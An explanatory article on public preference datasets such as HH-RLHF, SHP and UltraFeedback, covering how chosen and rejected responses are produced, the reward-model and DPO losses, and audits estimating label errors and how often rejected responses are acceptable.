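# What the rejected side of public preference datasets contains

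## Preference pairs and how the public datasets were built

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more answers and a judgement about which is better. Companies and academic groups use these datasets in the last stages of building a chatbot. A language model trained only to continue text will often ramble, or help with requests its makers would want it to refuse, and comparisons between answers are a fairly cheap way to correct this. The usual format keeps two answers per prompt, labelled "chosen" and "rejected". Researchers who later read the rejected answers found that many are acceptable and some are better than the chosen ones.

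HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, is the preference dataset researchers have examined most. In one record, a person asks how to make twice-baked potatoes. The chosen response describes potatoes "boiled, then baked in the oven, then baked again", and the rejected response is "What is a twice-baked potato?" *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) includes this pair among its examples. The chosen response gives rough steps but omits mashing and refilling the potatoes, so neither response is enough to make the dish. The label records only that a crowdworker found the chosen response more helpful than the other, not whether it was good.

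A prompt with two responses and such a label is a preference pair. "Chosen" and "rejected" refer only to the direction of the label.

### The two loss functions

Developers use preference pairs to train a chatbot in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model on the pairs. This is a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. They then adjust the policy, the language model that writes the responses, until its responses get high scores. Anthropic's papers call the reward model a "preference model".

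Training a reward model requires some rule that connects scores to labels. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, apply it to HH-RLHF in the usual form:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

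Here $x$ is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The function $r_\theta$ is the reward model, with $\theta$ standing for its adjustable parameters, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over all pairs. For one pair the loss is

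$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. At a margin of 0, the model gives the two answers even odds of being preferred, and the loss is about 0.69. At a margin of 2, the chosen answer's probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. At a margin of −2, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the margin, so scores of 5 and 3 produce the same loss as scores of −5 and −7. A reward model trained this way therefore gets no direct information about whether a pair contains two good answers or two terrible ones, or about where "acceptable" begins.

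Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to earn high reward without drifting far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. A positive constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. For any given reward $r$, the best policy under that penalty has a known form:

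$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses and disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

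$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Each logarithm measures how much more likely the policy is than the reference model to write that response. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) describes these log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, as implicit rewards. The loss again depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so it falls when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

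Both losses could make use of more information than a single label supplies. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* works out what perfect training by either route would produce if a dataset recorded $\alpha$, the share of raters who prefer the chosen response:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

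If raters split evenly, the last factor is 1 and training leaves the pair's ratio unchanged. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) used $\beta = 0.1$ to train on HH-RLHF. At that value, a 60–40 split multiplies the ratio by about 58. Most datasets do not report $\alpha$. If a single vote is taken at face value, $\alpha = 1$ and the ideal ratio is infinite. Real training stops well short of that, but it starts out treating an evenly split preference and a unanimous one the same way.

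### Rejection by a crowdworker: HH-RLHF

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected the data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* from live conversations. Crowdworkers, most of them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, chatted with Anthropic's language models, nearly all of which had 52 billion parameters. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two responses, from the same model or from two different ones, and picked one. The conversation continued from the chosen response and typically yielded about four comparisons.

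The dataset has two parts, which differ in how a response comes to be rejected. For the helpful part, workers asked for advice or for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmless part, they did red teaming, which means they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, and picked the *more harmful* response. The response they picked became the rejected one, and the other became the chosen one, although nobody endorsed it. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, leaves out this reversal when it describes the label as marking the response "deemed more helpful or harmless".

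Red teaming also affected the prompts. Each conversation continued from the more harmful response, so it tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues came to think that this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to let conversations move in the better direction. Bai and colleagues also let workers decide what counted as harm. Chehbouni and colleagues found red-teaming prompts that ranged from a question about alphabet soup to requests about violent crime, all weighted equally in the data.

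Workers had to choose one response and could indicate how strongly they preferred it, but they could not record that both were bad. Detailed instructions for the helpful task told them to click near the middle of the scale when the two responses were equally helpful or unhelpful, especially when both had serious problems. Bai and colleagues then discarded every comparison at the weakest strength and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight. This should have removed many close calls and pairs of bad responses from the helpful part of the dataset, but it depended on workers following the instruction. A worker who saw one awful response and one slightly less awful one could reasonably click a strong preference.

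One surviving pair, probably from the harmless part, concerns pranks on a "nerd" at school. The chosen response suggests finding someone gullible, telling them they will win the lottery and tricking them out of a wallet or phone. The rejected response suggests filling the victim's locker with dog poop. Oprea and Bâra reasonably regard both as problematic. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice" because the format makes the less harmful response look harmless.

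Early in the project, about 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues selected workers mainly by the quality and variety of their dialogues, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges, and did not filter them by agreement on labels. When Anthropic's researchers later compared labels on about 320 test examples, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, though they suspected that this was a poor subsample. They also did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and noticed that workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. The rejected response can therefore be the better one even when the label accurately records the worker's preference.

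Rejected responses also come from models of quite different quality. The first batch, of 44,000 helpful and 42,000 harmless comparisons, used Anthropic's initial model. For the second batch, of 52,000 helpful and 2,000 harmless comparisons, a reward model screened candidate responses, usually 16 at a time, before workers saw any. A rejected response in this batch had therefore typically been ranked above other candidates already, so its rejection is little evidence of poor quality. A third batch of 22,000 helpful comparisons came from models that had already gone through RLHF. Oprea and Bâra count 160,800 training pairs and about 8,550 test pairs in the public version.

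### Rejection by votes

The responses in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) are Reddit comments, which nobody wrote to train a model. The dataset holds 385,000 preferences in 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice, according to a copy of its description hosted by DagsHub. The rejected comment is the one with fewer votes. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* adds the condition that the chosen comment must also be the later of the two. This makes sense as a correction, since an older comment has had more time to collect votes.

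Voters may never have compared the two comments directly, and they upvote for different reasons. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes instructions for a model that predicts SHP's labels, with a warning that people also upvote answers for being interesting or entertaining. A correct and complete comment can therefore be rejected in favor of a funnier one. The same comment can also be rejected in one pair and chosen in another, depending on which comment from the thread it is paired with.

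Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". A 2023 release contains about 33,000 of these conversations. HH-RLHF didn't offer the tie or "both are bad" options, and a file with one chosen and one rejected column can't record them. Anyone who converts Arena votes into preference pairs has to drop the conversations with those votes or invent a winner for them.

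For PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, annotators recorded separately which response was more helpful and which was safer, so the same response can be chosen for helpfulness and rejected for safety. Each response is also labeled safe or unsafe. Whoever trains on the data decides which of the two comparisons to use, and can see from the labels when both responses are unsafe.

### Rejection by scores

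UltraFeedback began as a set of scored responses rather than pairs. Its makers took more than 60,000 prompts from existing public collections and sampled four responses to each from a pool of 17 language models. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored the responses for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It saw all four responses together when giving these detailed ratings, which the dataset's paper, *UltraFeedback* (2023), recommends to keep its standards consistent.

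A response becomes the rejected one only when someone turns the scores into pairs. The dataset's makers did this to train a reward model, UltraRM, and later users have built their own pairs from the same scores. Four responses allow six different pairs. A common method takes the highest-scoring response as chosen and one of the other three as rejected, so if all four responses were good, the rejected one is good too. Djuhera and colleagues report pairs in which both responses have the same score, so the choice between them was arbitrary.

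HelpSteer2, from the chip company Nvidia, uses human ratings instead of GPT-4's. A pool of more than 1,000 annotators rated responses to 10,681 prompts for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Djuhera and colleagues made pairs by comparing mean scores, a method they call simplistic. Complexity and verbosity are not obviously good qualities, so a response can be rejected for being simple and short.

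### Rejection by inheritance

Much recent training uses mixtures, which combine pairs from several older datasets. TuluDPO, which the Allen Institute for AI assembled for its Tulu 3 models, has 272,898 pairs from more than seven sources, including UltraFeedback. Its responses come from a wide range of open and commercial models. The mixture has no information about the quality of individual pairs, so a user cannot easily tell whether a rejected response was much worse than the chosen one, slightly worse, or rejected by mistake.

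The ORPO mixture, named after a training method related to DPO, is smaller, at 44,218 pairs. Maxime Labonne compiled it, keeping pairs whose chosen response met a minimum score. This filter set no maximum score for the rejected response, so a pair of two excellent responses would pass.

In at least one public dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, the rejected response is supposed to be defective. It has over 55,000 pairs of programs, and its maker deliberately inserted bugs into the rejected versions. But Djuhera and colleagues found many pairs in which the two programs differ only in whether they include explanatory comments.

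Half of the eight general datasets below kept enough information to identify a both-bad pair. Conversion to the chosen/rejected format usually removes it.

| Dataset | Year | Size | Source of responses | Source of labels | Tie possible? | "Both bad" possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | 160,800 training and about 8,550 test pairs | Anthropic's models | Crowdworkers | Only as a weak preference, later discarded | No |
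| SHP | 2023 | 385,000 pairs | Reddit users | Reddit votes | No | No |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | Over 60,000 prompts, four responses each | 17 language models | GPT-4 scores | Yes, as equal scores | Yes, as two low scores |
| Chatbot Arena | 2023 | About 33,000 conversations | Anonymous language models | Website visitors | Yes | Yes |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2024 (full version) | About 166,800 comparisons | Llama-family models | Human annotators with AI help | No | For safety, through a label on each response |
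| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | 10,681 prompts | Mostly language models | Human ratings on five scales | Yes, as equal ratings | Yes, as two low ratings |
| TuluDPO | 2024 | 272,898 pairs | Many open and commercial models | Inherited, largely AI ratings | No | No |
| ORPO mixture | 2024 | 44,218 pairs | Inherited | Inherited, with a minimum score for the chosen response | No | No |

### Use in 2026

HH-RLHF, the oldest of these datasets, is still in regular use. Chehbouni and colleagues counted more than 200 models trained on it by 2024. In April 2026, Oprea and Bâra used it to compare ten models as predictors of human preference. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (March 2026) trains and tests on it and calls it a standard benchmark. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (May 2026) uses HH-RLHF together with SHP. In late 2025, Djuhera and colleagues trained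 models on the newer collections UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, TuluDPO and the ORPO mixture.

Training "on HH-RLHF" can mean training on different data. The March paper dropped long samples and kept 70,781 training pairs, fewer than half of the public total. The May paper kept only the last 300 characters of each conversation, roughly 50 words, which in many cases must cut off the question and part of the answer. If a worker rejected a response because of how it began, the remaining text may look flawless.

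Newer tools are also trained on older labels. Djuhera and colleagues checked the order of responses within pairs in their five datasets using a reward model called FsfairX, whose training data included HH-RLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback. Its scores for UltraFeedback pairs are therefore not fully independent of the labels being checked.

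## The kinds of pair, and how auditors tell them apart

An auditor rereading a preference pair has to decide whether each response is acceptable and whether the label favours the better one. Let $q(y)$ be the quality a judge assigns to response $y$, and $\tau$ the lowest quality that judge would accept. Most of what auditors have found falls into five cases.

| Kind of pair | Condition | In words |
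|---|---|---|
| Good over bad | $q(y_c) \ge \tau > q(y_r)$ | The chosen response would do and the rejected one would not |
| Both acceptable | $q(y_c) \ge \tau$ and $q(y_r) \ge \tau$ | Either response would do |
| Both bad | $q(y_c) < \tau$ and $q(y_r) < \tau$ | Each response is harmful, wrong or useless |
| Reversed label | $q(y_r)$ is clearly above $q(y_c)$ | The label marks the better response as rejected |
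| Ambiguous | The sign of $q(y_c) - q(y_r)$ varies between careful judges | The responses are very close, or the choice is a matter of taste |

These cases overlap, so shares from different audits need not add up to 100%. For example, a pair of good answers also has a reversed label if the rejected one is clearly better. A pair's category also depends on $\tau$. The label on the twice-baked potato pair from HH-RLHF has the order right, but a judge who accepts rough steps would call the pair good over bad, while a judge who expects a recipe that works would call both answers bad.

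### Mistakes and matters of taste

When a second judge disagrees with a label, the original worker may have made a mistake or may have wanted something else. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both from HH-RLHF, which the team audited in 2024. In one pair, a user collecting ideas for dates likes the suggestion of board games and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" The chosen response claims to be an expert on board games and offers to design a custom one. The rejected response suggests dancing, a beach, a long walk or cooking together. Yeh and colleagues call the label a mistake because the user may have meant other games or other activities, and the chosen response recommends neither.

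In another pair, a user asks for more things to do in San Diego. The chosen response suggests Legoland and the zoo, and the rejected one suggests shopping and craft beer. Yeh and colleagues attribute the choice to taste, since a Lego fan and a keen shopper would choose differently. But the assistant had already recommended the zoo and the user had asked for something new, so a stricter reader could call this label a mistake too. Whether an auditor counts a pair as ambiguous or its label as reversed therefore depends partly on how closely they read.

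Datasets with several annotators per pair give a better idea of how often taste is involved. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

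Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes, several of which could apply to one pair. The most common was length, a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Vague prompts, which led to responses based on different interpretations, contributed to 20% and 22%. Errors in a response, such as invented facts, contributed to 14% and 24%. The sorting itself required judgement. When three of the researchers classified the same disputes independently, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6.

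So when careful people disagree about a pair, taste is the more likely explanation. Mistakes may still be common, because annotators can also be wrong together. If all four annotators prefer a fluent but false response to a clumsy but true one, the pair counts as agreement. Responses in HH-RLHF also come from weaker models, so outright errors probably account for more of its disputed pairs.

### A vote by eight reward models

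HH-RLHF has 160,800 pairs, too many for three people to reread, so Yeh and colleagues first sorted them with reward models. They picked eight with high scores on RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model rates the better of two responses higher. Each model judged both responses in every pair, and its judgement matched the label if it rated the chosen response higher. Three people then relabelled 40 pairs from each of four groups, 160 in all. The last column of the table below is calculated from the others.

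| Group | Models agreeing with the label | Share of dataset | Pairs relabelled | Share of dataset per relabelled pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 7.11% | 40 | 0.18% |
| Low agreement | 1–3 | 18.66% | 40 | 0.47% |
| High and full agreement | 4–8 | 74.23% | 80 | 0.93% on average |

Thus, 25.77% of the labels had the support of fewer than half of the models. The no-agreement group is too large to be an accident. If each model independently disagreed with 30% of labels, all eight would disagree with the label on $0.3^8$, or about 0.007%, of pairs. The actual share is about a thousand times higher, so the disagreements must have a common cause, which could be a real mistake in the labels or a bias the models share.

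The models may well share biases because they are closely related. Three build on Llama 3 8B and four on Mistral 7B, and at least five had HH-RLHF itself in their training data. Training on a wrong label makes a model more likely to reproduce it, so the vote probably missed some reversed labels that these models had learned. The models were also not especially strong judges, scoring between 50.7% and 76.8% on RewardBench's hard chat comparisons, where guessing would score 50%.

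### Relabelling with four options

The three relabellers could mark the chosen response as better, the rejected response as better, both as good or both as bad. In the no-agreement group, they usually found the rejected response more appropriate, in the helpful and harmless parts alike. From their notes and labels, Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliable labels:

| Source | Example from HH-RLHF | Kind of pair |
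|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by the original worker | The board-game question above | Reversed label |
| Subjective questions without context | The San Diego question above | Ambiguous |
| Different criteria | One response asks follow-up questions about laundry, and the other gives advice at once | Ambiguous |
| Different thresholds | Both responses give weak tips for meeting people, but some readers like the wording of one | Ambiguous, often close to both bad |
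| Harmful suggestions in both | Both responses help the user kill birds or cheat in exams | Both bad |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both | Both responses wander off into talk about TV shows | Both bad |

Among pairs on which the three relabellers agreed least, Yeh and colleagues attributed 37% of the unreliability to different thresholds, 29% to different criteria and 28% to subjective questions. The four options make thresholds matter because two people can agree that both responses are weak, yet one marks "both are bad" while the other picks the less weak one. Among pairs in which the relabellers agreed that both responses were bad, 39% involved harmful suggestions, 36% misinformation or irrelevance, and 25% different criteria.

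No source in the list corresponds to a pair in which both responses are acceptable, although the form had an option for it. Yeh and colleagues were looking for reasons to distrust a label, and pairs of good responses came up only when people disagreed over which was better. The form also couldn't distinguish a pair with one good and one bad response from a pair with two good responses, one of them better, because a relabeller would mark the chosen response as better in both cases. The audit therefore cannot show how many rejected responses were good enough.

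### From 64% to a share of the dataset

Yeh and colleagues report that 64% of the no-agreement group, the pairs whose labels all eight models disagreed with, are human mistakes. They used this figure to justify reversing the group's labels in a cleaned version of the dataset. If 64% of the group's original labels are backwards, that would be $0.64 \times 7.11\% \approx 4.6\%$ of all pairs, or about 7,300 pairs in the training set.

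However, it's unclear how many pairs the 64% is based on. It can't be the 40 pairs that people relabelled in this group, because 25 out of 40 is 62.5% and 26 is 65%. A count of 21 out of 33 would fit, perhaps because the researchers classified only the pairs they considered unreliable. In that case, 21 of the 40 pairs had reversed labels, which is 52.5% of the group and 3.7% of the dataset. The sample is also small. Treating 21 out of 33 as a random draw gives a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 78%, or 3.3% to 5.5% of the dataset.

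Yeh and colleagues also make a different claim, that 64% of human mistakes occur within the no-agreement group. In that case, 21 out of 33 would mean that people found 33 mistakes in the whole sample, 12 of them in other groups. If all 12 were in the low-agreement group, they would represent another $12/40 \times 18.66\% = 5.6\%$ of the dataset, and the total would be over 9%.

On either reading, the 4.6% figure leaves out reversed labels in the other groups. Those groups hold 93% of the dataset, so even a low error rate there would matter. A single reversed label among the 80 pairs in the high- and full-agreement groups would represent nearly 1% of HH-RLHF. The figure is best treated as a rough estimate of the mistakes that all eight models caught.

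### What each method can detect

Auditors have used four main methods on preference pairs. They differ in what they can detect as well as in cost.

| Method | Can detect | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human relabelling | All five kinds, if the form allows for them | Falsehoods that sound right, and anything outside a small sample |
| LLM judge | Whatever its instructions ask for | Errors that language models share, and kinds of pair its instructions exclude |
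| Reward-model vote | Likely reversed labels, across a whole dataset | Whether either response is acceptable |
| Automatic outlier detection | Labels that look unusual for similar examples | Common, systematic errors, and the difference between a relative label and a wrong one |

Human relabelling is the most flexible method, but people don't give stable answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compares rating each response separately with ranking the same responses against each other. The two methods gave contradictory preferences in about 60% of the data. Responses tied in 30.9% of human rankings and in 40.8% of comparisons based on human ratings. An audit that uses ratings will therefore tend to find more close pairs than one that uses rankings, even in the same dataset.

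Humans are also poor at noticing some errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and Blunsom (2023) varied the assertiveness of responses and found that it distorted annotators' judgments of how many factual errors the responses contained. So relabelling HH-RLHF can repeat the original workers' mistakes, especially if the new judges don't look anything up.

LLM judges can read far more pairs, but what they report depends on their instructions. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (July 2026), Song, Watson and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to look for wrong labels in HH-RLHF. A smaller model first selected pairs whose labels fitted badly with those on similar prompts. Gemini then read each selected pair next to a similar one with a conflicting label. They told it not to flag a pair if both responses were poor or if neither was clearly better. The resulting counts therefore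 cover reversed labels and don't show how many pairs are ambiguous or have two bad responses.

Song and colleagues also gave the cases from the test set to Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 4 Maverick. These two and Gemini all agreed on only 48% of cases, compared with the 25% expected if each had tossed a coin to decide whether there was an error. Gemini confirmed 191 errors, at least two of the three judges confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. According to Song and colleagues, the judges differed mainly in how strict they were before calling a label wrong. Even with current models, then, the error count is five times higher with Gemini alone than with a unanimous panel. A unanimous panel can still be wrong, since language models may share preferences that people do not.

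A reward-model vote takes even fewer resources. Most of the eight models in the 2024 audit needed under five hours on a single graphics processor to score all of HH-RLHF. But most reward models learn only from differences between scores, so a high score doesn't reliably mean that a response is acceptable. One of the eight, ArmoRM, had also learned from absolute ratings, but the vote discarded that information because it recorded only which response each model scored higher.

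A large margin between two responses' reward scores does not prove that one is much better. Zhang and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, then among the strongest public reward models, on MultiPref. Where annotators agreed on a winner, the model gave the response it scored higher an average 84% chance of being preferred. Where most annotators had called the pair a tie, the average was still 76%. Reward models can therefore agree on a clear winner between two responses that people would call both acceptable or both bad.

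### Outlier detection and the 39% figure

The highest published estimate of label noise in HH-RLHF comes from automatic outlier detection. In May 2026, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran a program called Cleanlab on five datasets, including HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. It flagged nearly two fifths of HH-RLHF and almost half of SHP:

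| Dataset | Original label | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm, 0–3 | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, 0–4 | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Overall score, 1–10 | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Chosen or rejected | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | More or fewer votes than another comment | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

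Pan and colleagues describe the upper end of this range as severe corruption. Whether that is right depends on what Cleanlab was checking. It uses a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed for ordinary classification, such as deciding which animal is in a photo. A classifier first predicts the probability of each class for every example, without having trained on that example. The method then sets a threshold for each class $j$, equal to the average probability of $j$ among the examples that already carry that label:

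$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p(j \mid x)$$

Here $X_j$ is the set of examples with label $j$ and $\hat p(j \mid x)$ is the predicted probability. The method counts an example as a likely error if its predicted probability for a class other than its label reaches that class's threshold. Northcutt and colleagues assume that every example has one true label and that the chance of mislabelling depends only on the true class.

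"Rejected" describes a response only in relation to another response, whereas the correct label for a photo of a leopard doesn't depend on the other photos in the collection. Pan and colleagues nevertheless scored responses one at a time. Their paper concerns reward models that take one prompt, one response and one label, and their 321,600 HH-RLHF samples are exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs, as expected if each response was a separate sample. Their appendix describes splitting the scores in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF at the median to make two classes, but they don't explain how they converted HH-RLHF or SHP. The only label available for HH-RLHF was whether a response was chosen or rejected, so Cleanlab presumably searched for rejected responses that resembled chosen ones, and vice versa.

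Such responses would be common even if every label were right. Suppose responses have a quality rank $u$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each is paired with another at random. If the labels are perfect, a response of rank $u$ is chosen whenever its partner ranks lower, which happens with probability $u$. The best a classifier can do with one response is to predict exactly that. The average prediction for chosen responses, which becomes the threshold, is then

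$$t_{\text{chosen}} = \int_0^1 u \cdot 2u \, du = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The method counts a rejected response as a likely error if its rank is at least two thirds, and the share of rejected responses that rank so high is

$$\int_{2/3}^{1} 2(1-u)\, du = \tfrac{1}{9}$$

The same share of chosen responses falls on the wrong side, so the basic rule flags about 11% of a dataset that has no errors at all. (Northcutt and colleagues also rescale the counts to match the size of each class, which raises the estimate to one in six.)

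A real classifier would do worse and therefore produce more flags. If its predictions all lie close to 50%, the thresholds do too, and about half of the responses end up on the wrong side. The figure for SHP, 47.77%, is close to that limit. This makes sense for Reddit comments, because vote counts depend heavily on what else people posted in the thread.

HH-RLHF is also difficult to audit because what counts as a chosen response varies with the prompt. For example, the chosen response in the school-prank pair resembles many rejected responses elsewhere in the harmless part, and a classifier could reasonably flag it. The flag would be a good reason to call the response bad, but it would not show that the rejected response was better.

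The pattern across the five datasets fits this explanation better than it fits careless human labelling. People also supplied the HelpSteer scores, and Cleanlab flagged only 3.58% of those. The three datasets with low estimates have absolute scores, while the two with high estimates have relative labels. The difference in method could also matter, and some of the flagged HH-RLHF responses surely belong to pairs with reversed labels. But the 38.97% figure doesn't separate these from good rejected responses or bad chosen ones, so it shouldn't be compared with the 4.6% estimate as if both counted mistakes. Pan and colleagues trained their own reward models only on the three datasets with scores, so they did not test whether discarding the flagged HH-RLHF samples would help.

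Outlier detection can also find too few errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes an expert review of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The method had left 89% of the images unflagged, and the experts found that about 16% of those had wrong labels. Counting these errors raised the estimated error rate from 6% to nearly 20%.

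The misses are worst when the same mistake recurs. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports this problem in a collection of 400,000 labelled documents, where a classifier learned systematic errors as correct and then predicted them with confidence. HH-RLHF is vulnerable to the same problem because its workers liked responses with broken web links. A classifier trained on enough of those choices would learn to associate such links with chosen responses and would be unlikely to flag them.

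## Pairs in which both responses are acceptable

None of the audits described so far counted the rejected responses that were good enough to use. That requires judging each response separately. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI in 2025) did this for the entire training set of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from April 2024, read all 321,600 conversations one at a time, without the crowdworkers' labels, and filled in a form about the assistant's last response in each. Most of the questions were yes-or-no, such as whether the response was helpful, harmless or a refusal.

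Most rejected responses passed. The first two columns of figures below are from Revel and colleagues. The last two are calculated from them.

| GPT-4 Turbo's label | Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Pairs where both have the label, at least | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 78.2% | 70.3% | 48.5% | 70.3% |
| Harmless | 94.2% | 89.5% | 83.7% | 89.5% |
| Coherent | 87.3% | 79.8% | 67.1% | 79.8% |
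| Honest | 96.3% | 93.5% | 89.8% | 93.5% |

### From responses to pairs

Totals for chosen and rejected responses don't show how the responses are paired, but they do set limits. If $h_c$ is the share of chosen responses with a label and $h_r$ the share of rejected ones, then

$$h_c + h_r - 1 \;\le\; P(\text{both have it}) \;\le\; \min(h_c, h_r)$$

The share of pairs with two helpful responses is at least $0.782 + 0.703 - 1 = 0.485$ and at most 0.703. It is lowest if no pair has two unhelpful responses, so that the chosen response is unhelpful in 21.8% of pairs and the rejected one is unhelpful in a different 29.7%. It is highest if every unhelpful chosen response is paired with an unhelpful rejected one. For harmlessness, the limits are $0.942 + 0.895 - 1 = 0.837$ and 0.895.

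Revel and colleagues also report that the two responses had the same labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of pairs, so at most 27 pairs in every 100 can combine a helpful response with an unhelpful one. Every 100 pairs contain 148.5 helpful responses on average. If 27 of these are in mixed pairs, the other 121.5 make up about 61 pairs, which raises the minimum share of pairs with two helpful responses from 48.5% to about 61%.

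A response that is helpful but harmful would not do as an answer, so the more useful figure is the share of pairs in which both responses are helpful *and* harmless. Similar counting gives a minimum for this too:

1. Every 100 pairs contain 51.5 unhelpful labels and 16.3 harmful ones, or 67.8 bad labels in total.
2. Each of the 27 pairs whose labels differ has at least one bad label. That leaves at most 40.8 for the other 73 pairs.
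3. In those 73 pairs the two responses have the same labels, so bad labels come in twos. They can affect at most 20.4 pairs.
4. At least $73 - 20.4 = 52.6$ pairs therefore have no bad labels at all.

By GPT-4 Turbo's standards, both responses are acceptable in between about 53% and 70% of HH-RLHF pairs. Many of these pairs may still be ranked correctly, since a worker can reasonably prefer one good answer to another.

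### How far this depends on the labeller

GPT-4 Turbo's standards were probably too low. On the form, it had to judge whether a response was "harmless to the human", meaning the user, so a response that helped the user hurt someone else could pass. This matters most in the harmless part of the dataset, where many prompts are requests for that kind of help. The form also didn't define "helpful". Revel and colleagues had tried graded scales, such as 1 to 3, but the model applied them inconsistently, so they mostly used yes-or-no questions. A barely useful answer and an excellent one therefore get the same label.

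The honesty figures are another reason for caution. GPT-4 Turbo labelled about 95% of the responses honest, even though they came from 2022 models that sometimes gave users broken web links. It was probably judging whether a response sounded sincere without checking its facts. If so, it would also have labelled many confident but false answers as helpful.

Revel and colleagues tested the labels by having two small open models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, relabel a random 1% of the data. Agreement with GPT-4 Turbo was high on harmlessness and coherence, somewhat lower on helpfulness, and poor on eloquence and tone. The test is only mildly reassuring, because both models were weaker than GPT-4 Turbo and could easily have missed the same errors.

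If a stricter judge called ten percentage points fewer responses helpful on each side, the simple minimum for pairs with two helpful responses would fall from 48.5% to 28.5%, and the maximum from 70.3% to 60.3%. It is therefore safer to claim that most rejected responses are helpful than that most pairs contain two helpful responses.

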